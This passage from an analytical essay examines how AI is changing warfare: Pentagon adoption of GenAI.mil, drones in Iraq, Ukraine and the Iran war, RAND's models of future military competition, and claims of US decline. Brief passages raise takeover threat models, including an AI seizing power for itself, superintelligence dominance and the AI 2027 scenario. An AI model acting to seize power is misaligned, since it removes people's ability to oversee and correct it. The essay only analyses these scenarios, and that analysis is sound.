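The American military has also gained access to commercial AI models quickly. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff these models for office work and other tasks. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the platform's expansion to include ChatGPT and Grok. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of release. In 2018, by contrast, Horowitz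 compared military AI to a stage before the first tanks.

Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, gives the best figures on use. About 80,000 people in the department used generative AI at the start of 2025. By September 2026, 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had tried GenAI.mil, and about 500,000, or one in six of all personnel, used it almost every day. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reports a higher total from the same week, so officials were probably counting in different ways.

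Daily use doesn't show whether the military fights any better. Someone who uses AI to summarize emails counts as a heavy user, just as a fort with one dynamo for its searchlight counted as having electricity. More use also brings new shortages. At the conference Harper covered, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that neither the department nor industry has enough computing power to put AI into everything.

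#### Helicopters and drones

Steckler, who served as an Army aviation officer, describes a case that closely resembles the Royal Navy's trouble with aircraft carriers. In Iraq in 2006, an Army task force that had kept experimenting with different uses for its drones paired them with Apache helicopters. Its commander said this raised the share of successful missions from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent.

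The Army treated drones mainly as assistants for helicopter pilots. From 2014 it paired Apaches with the Shadow, an aging drone that some units eventually left behind when they deployed. In 2016 the general in charge of the Army's aviation center explained why he did not want many more drones: "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms." The pairing program lasted until 2025 because officers who reported success were promoted and junior leaders had few ways to report problems.

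A larger program, Replicator, also fell short. In 2023 the Pentagon promised thousands of cheap autonomous weapons within two years, but had delivered only hundreds by the deadline. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each and had struggled in Ukraine. Many of Ukraine's drones cost less than $1,000. Officials involved blamed existing contracts and a selection committee whose members may have lacked technical expertise. Ruzic (2026) likewise argues in *Constraint Breeds Lethality* that America's problem is its institutions, not its technology.

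The Pentagon can move faster when it has a reason to. In the summer of 2025, SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps fifteen employees, won a contract for a cheap attack drone called LUCAS. Less than a year later, the US used it in combat against Iran. Its designers had copied the Iranian Shahed, so the US military caught up by imitating a much weaker one.

Steckler groups the obstacles to military AI into eight kinds, including technical problems, culture, factories, testing and oversight. He expects that a major war with China would lower most of them but that some changes would come too late. The United States would still need drone parts that don't come from China, and its forces would need new training and supply systems. He thinks software on its own will spread more easily than drones, though it will face many of the same problems.

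### Two wars with AI

The Iran war shows how AI can speed up one part of an operation without speeding up the rest. The American military used the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven and combines intelligence from many sources. An intelligence official cited by Steckler said image-recognition software had raised the number of targets Maven's users could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude had raised it to 5,000.

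American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, or about 340 a day. If the official's figure is right, planners could process nearly fifteen times as many targets as the military hit. At that rate, the limit was probably the supply of aircraft, bombs or targets worth hitting, so even faster software would have made little difference.

The strikes also gave the United States little control. Scharre notes in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. In June its government was still in power and still restricting traffic through the Strait of Hormuz. As in 1991, a large technological lead helped more with hitting targets than with changing a government.

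In Ukraine, AI's main contribution has been guiding drones over the last part of their flight, when jamming often cuts the pilot's signal. According to a 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cited by Steckler, this raised the share of drones reaching their targets from about 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, a gain close to the one Joshi described. One Ukrainian company sells the equipment for $300 per drone.

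Expensive American missiles could guide themselves to a target decades ago, so the real change is in price. Horowitz calls this cheap accuracy "precise mass", and it does not require the coordinated swarms that many writers expect. He told ChinaTalk that one person might oversee 50 drones that find their own way over the final two kilometers without communicating with each other. The enemy could jam or hack any messages between them.

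These drones are still far from independent. Each needs at least one human pilot, and some trail a fiber-optic cable so that jamming can't break the connection to the pilot. Neither army has used them to win a quick victory like the one Germany won with tanks in France.

### RAND's four competitions

In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), Burdette and six co-authors at RAND try to look beyond current weapons. They divide warfare into four contests and use history and simple mathematical models to examine how AI would affect each one, assuming that neither side has a monopoly on advanced AI.

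#### Quantity and quality

ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes the study's main example. One side has 300 excellent robotic jets and the other has 950 cheaper drones. Each jet is nine times as good as a drone at shooting down enemy aircraft.

The model comes from Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who worked on it during the First World War. It assumes that every aircraft can shoot at the enemy throughout the battle. If *J* is the number of jets still flying, *D* is the number of drones and *k* is how fast one drone shoots down jets, then:

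- The drone side loses 9 × *k* × *J* aircraft per minute.
- The jet side loses *k* × *D* aircraft per minute.

With these loss rates, *D*² − 9*J*² stays the same for the whole battle. At the start it is 950² − 9 × 300², or 902,500 − 810,000 = 92,500. When the last jet is lost, *J* is zero, so *D*² is 92,500 and about 304 drones survive.

In this model, known as Lanchester's square law, a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's shots among more aircraft. A threefold advantage in numbers therefore cancels a ninefold advantage in quality.

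RAND estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental American XQ-58. For the price of about 200 J-20s, a country could buy 950 of the robotic fighters. That price difference would be enough to offset a quality advantage for the J-20 of up to 22 to 1.

The result depends heavily on the drones all fighting together. If they arrived in two equal waves, the jets would destroy both and about 200 jets would survive. Distance, poor communications or a lack of airfields could easily divide the drones in this way.

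RAND takes the ninefold figure from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet had about that advantage over the American P-51 Mustang. The researchers think this is probably close to the largest advantage either side could get against a capable rival. That is reasonable if both sides have similar AI. If only one state had superintelligence, it might do much better, and with a hundredfold advantage its 300 jets could match 3,000 drones.

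#### Hiding and finding

AI can search satellite images and radar signals much faster than people. But it can also help an army hide, for example by directing decoys, faking radio traffic and scheduling troop movements for when no satellite is overhead. RAND calls such systems "fog of war machines", which would be designed to confuse the enemy about which of many possible targets are real.

The researchers add that combining information from many sensors is a problem that computer scientists call NP-hard. No known method always solves such problems quickly, however powerful the computer. They conclude that even superintelligence could not guarantee a clear picture of the battlefield.

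That conclusion is correct but limited, because computers often find good enough answers to NP-hard problems and a navy hunting submarines doesn't need a perfect method. The more persuasive point is that no AI can analyze information it doesn't have. A new sensor could supply that information, so possible advances in undersea sensing matter a great deal.

#### Central and dispersed command

RAND researchers expect armies with powerful AI to keep a mixed system called mission command, in which senior officers set goals and local commanders decide how to reach them. They don't expect a shift to one brilliant central commander or to swarms that decide everything for themselves, because headquarters and units at the front each know things the other doesn't. Better AI would help both but would not remove this difference, especially when the enemy is jamming communications.

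#### Cyber offense and defense

Attackers currently have an advantage because they need to find only one flaw, while defenders have to protect everything. RAND thinks AI could reduce this advantage by helping programmers write software with fewer flaws. But an enemy that took over a defender's AI security system could use it to get into the whole network.

AI that finds software flaws may help attackers before AI that writes better code has much effect, because old software will remain in use for years. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave several large technology companies early access to a powerful model so that they could find and repair flaws first. Their advantage over attackers depended on Anthropic withholding the model from everyone else.

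RAND recommends that American forces use AI to support large numbers of cheap weapons, deception, mission command and resilient networks. These recommendations come from a preliminary framework, and the two recent wars test only parts of it.

### Scharre's case that the American lead is fading

Scharre thinks cheap drones and AI are taking away the technological advantage that the United States has relied on since the Cold War. Iran's attacks destroyed an American E-3 radar plane worth $300 million, leaving only 15 in the fleet. Defenders sometimes fired a $4 million Patriot missile at a Shahed drone worth $35,000 or less. The United States used about half of its Patriot missiles during the war.

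His argument is strongest on production. Ukraine makes four million drones a year, while the US Army is buying 50,000. Chinese companies dominate the market for small drones, and American manufacturers need alternatives to Chinese parts. The Pentagon plans to buy 340,000 cheap drones by 2027, less than a tenth of Ukraine's yearly output.

Scharre sees "essentially technological parity" between the United States and China in AI. Whether a lag of several months amounts to parity depends on how quickly armed forces adopt new models. If each military takes three years to adopt one, a seven-month lead gives little advantage. If the Pentagon really can put new models to work within 30 days, the same lead would mean that only its forces had them for half a year.

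Scharre also cites Stephen Biddle's research on land wars between 1956 and 1992, which found that the technological gap between the two sides averaged less than three years. Aschenbrenner estimates that the gap in the Gulf War, his main precedent, was 20 to 30 years, so that war was very unusual.

Cheap drones may matter less elsewhere than they do in Ukraine. An earlier essay in Foreign Affairs points out that neither side in Ukraine controls the air or can carry out large armored maneuvers, and that short-range drones suit these conditions. Foreign Affairs also argues that a war between the United States and China would be very different. Most drones could not cross the distances, and cheap ones could not get through strong air defenses. Longer range and better protection would reduce the price advantage that RAND's example depends on. This objection is weaker for bases near China, which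 cheap missiles and long-range drones could reach.

### Which features of the precedents fit

AI in late 2026 resembles each of the precedents in some ways:

| Precedent | Resembles AI so far | Differs from AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | A scarce physical input slows rivals | Rivals trail by months, and they can rent the input |
| Conquistadors | People welcome a newcomer that may help them against their rivals | No AI has seized power for itself |
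| HMS Dreadnought | Rivals copy quickly, and production matters more than invention | Weaker countries can afford many of the new weapons |
| Electricity | Many modest uses, with organizations slow to change | Basic access spread in years instead of decades |
| Combustion engine and computer | Several armed forces have the technology and use it differently | No major power has suffered a sudden defeat |

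The Dreadnought analogy fits best for competition between AI companies, and the electricity analogy fits best inside armed forces, which makes it hard to rely on a single precedent. AI models spread quickly, but the changes needed to make them militarily useful often spread slowly.

### What the record cannot test

Some claims already look doubtful. The United States had the world's best AI when it fought Iran, a far weaker country, but it did not achieve its aims. A lead in the AI of 2026 was not enough for a decisive strategic advantage.

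AI-risk writers claim that a state would dominate its rivals if it alone had superintelligence. No state has been in that position, so AI's record so far does not test the claim. Similarly, an observer in 1940 could have studied a thousand years of explosives and found nothing that suggested an atomic bomb, because that record, though accurate, covered chemical explosives and not nuclear fission.

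If the AI-risk argument is right, the early years should also look much like this. In *AI 2027*, China begins only months behind, and the Pentagon adopts new systems slowly until late in the story. Slow military adoption in 2026 is therefore weak evidence against the scenario.

The scenario's first step may be close. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter about "pacing" automated AI research, in which they claimed that the companies were close to fully automating AI research. The think tank IFP assessed the letter and found evidence of rapid progress toward full automation.

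If automated research begins to speed itself up, rivals should fall further behind even while they can still buy chips and copy the leader's answers. So far the average lag of open-weight models has grown only from three months to four. A nine-month Chinese lag would be hard to interpret, because stricter chip controls could cause it without any acceleration in American research. The first signs of a widening lead might also appear only in unreleased models, which the public can't test.
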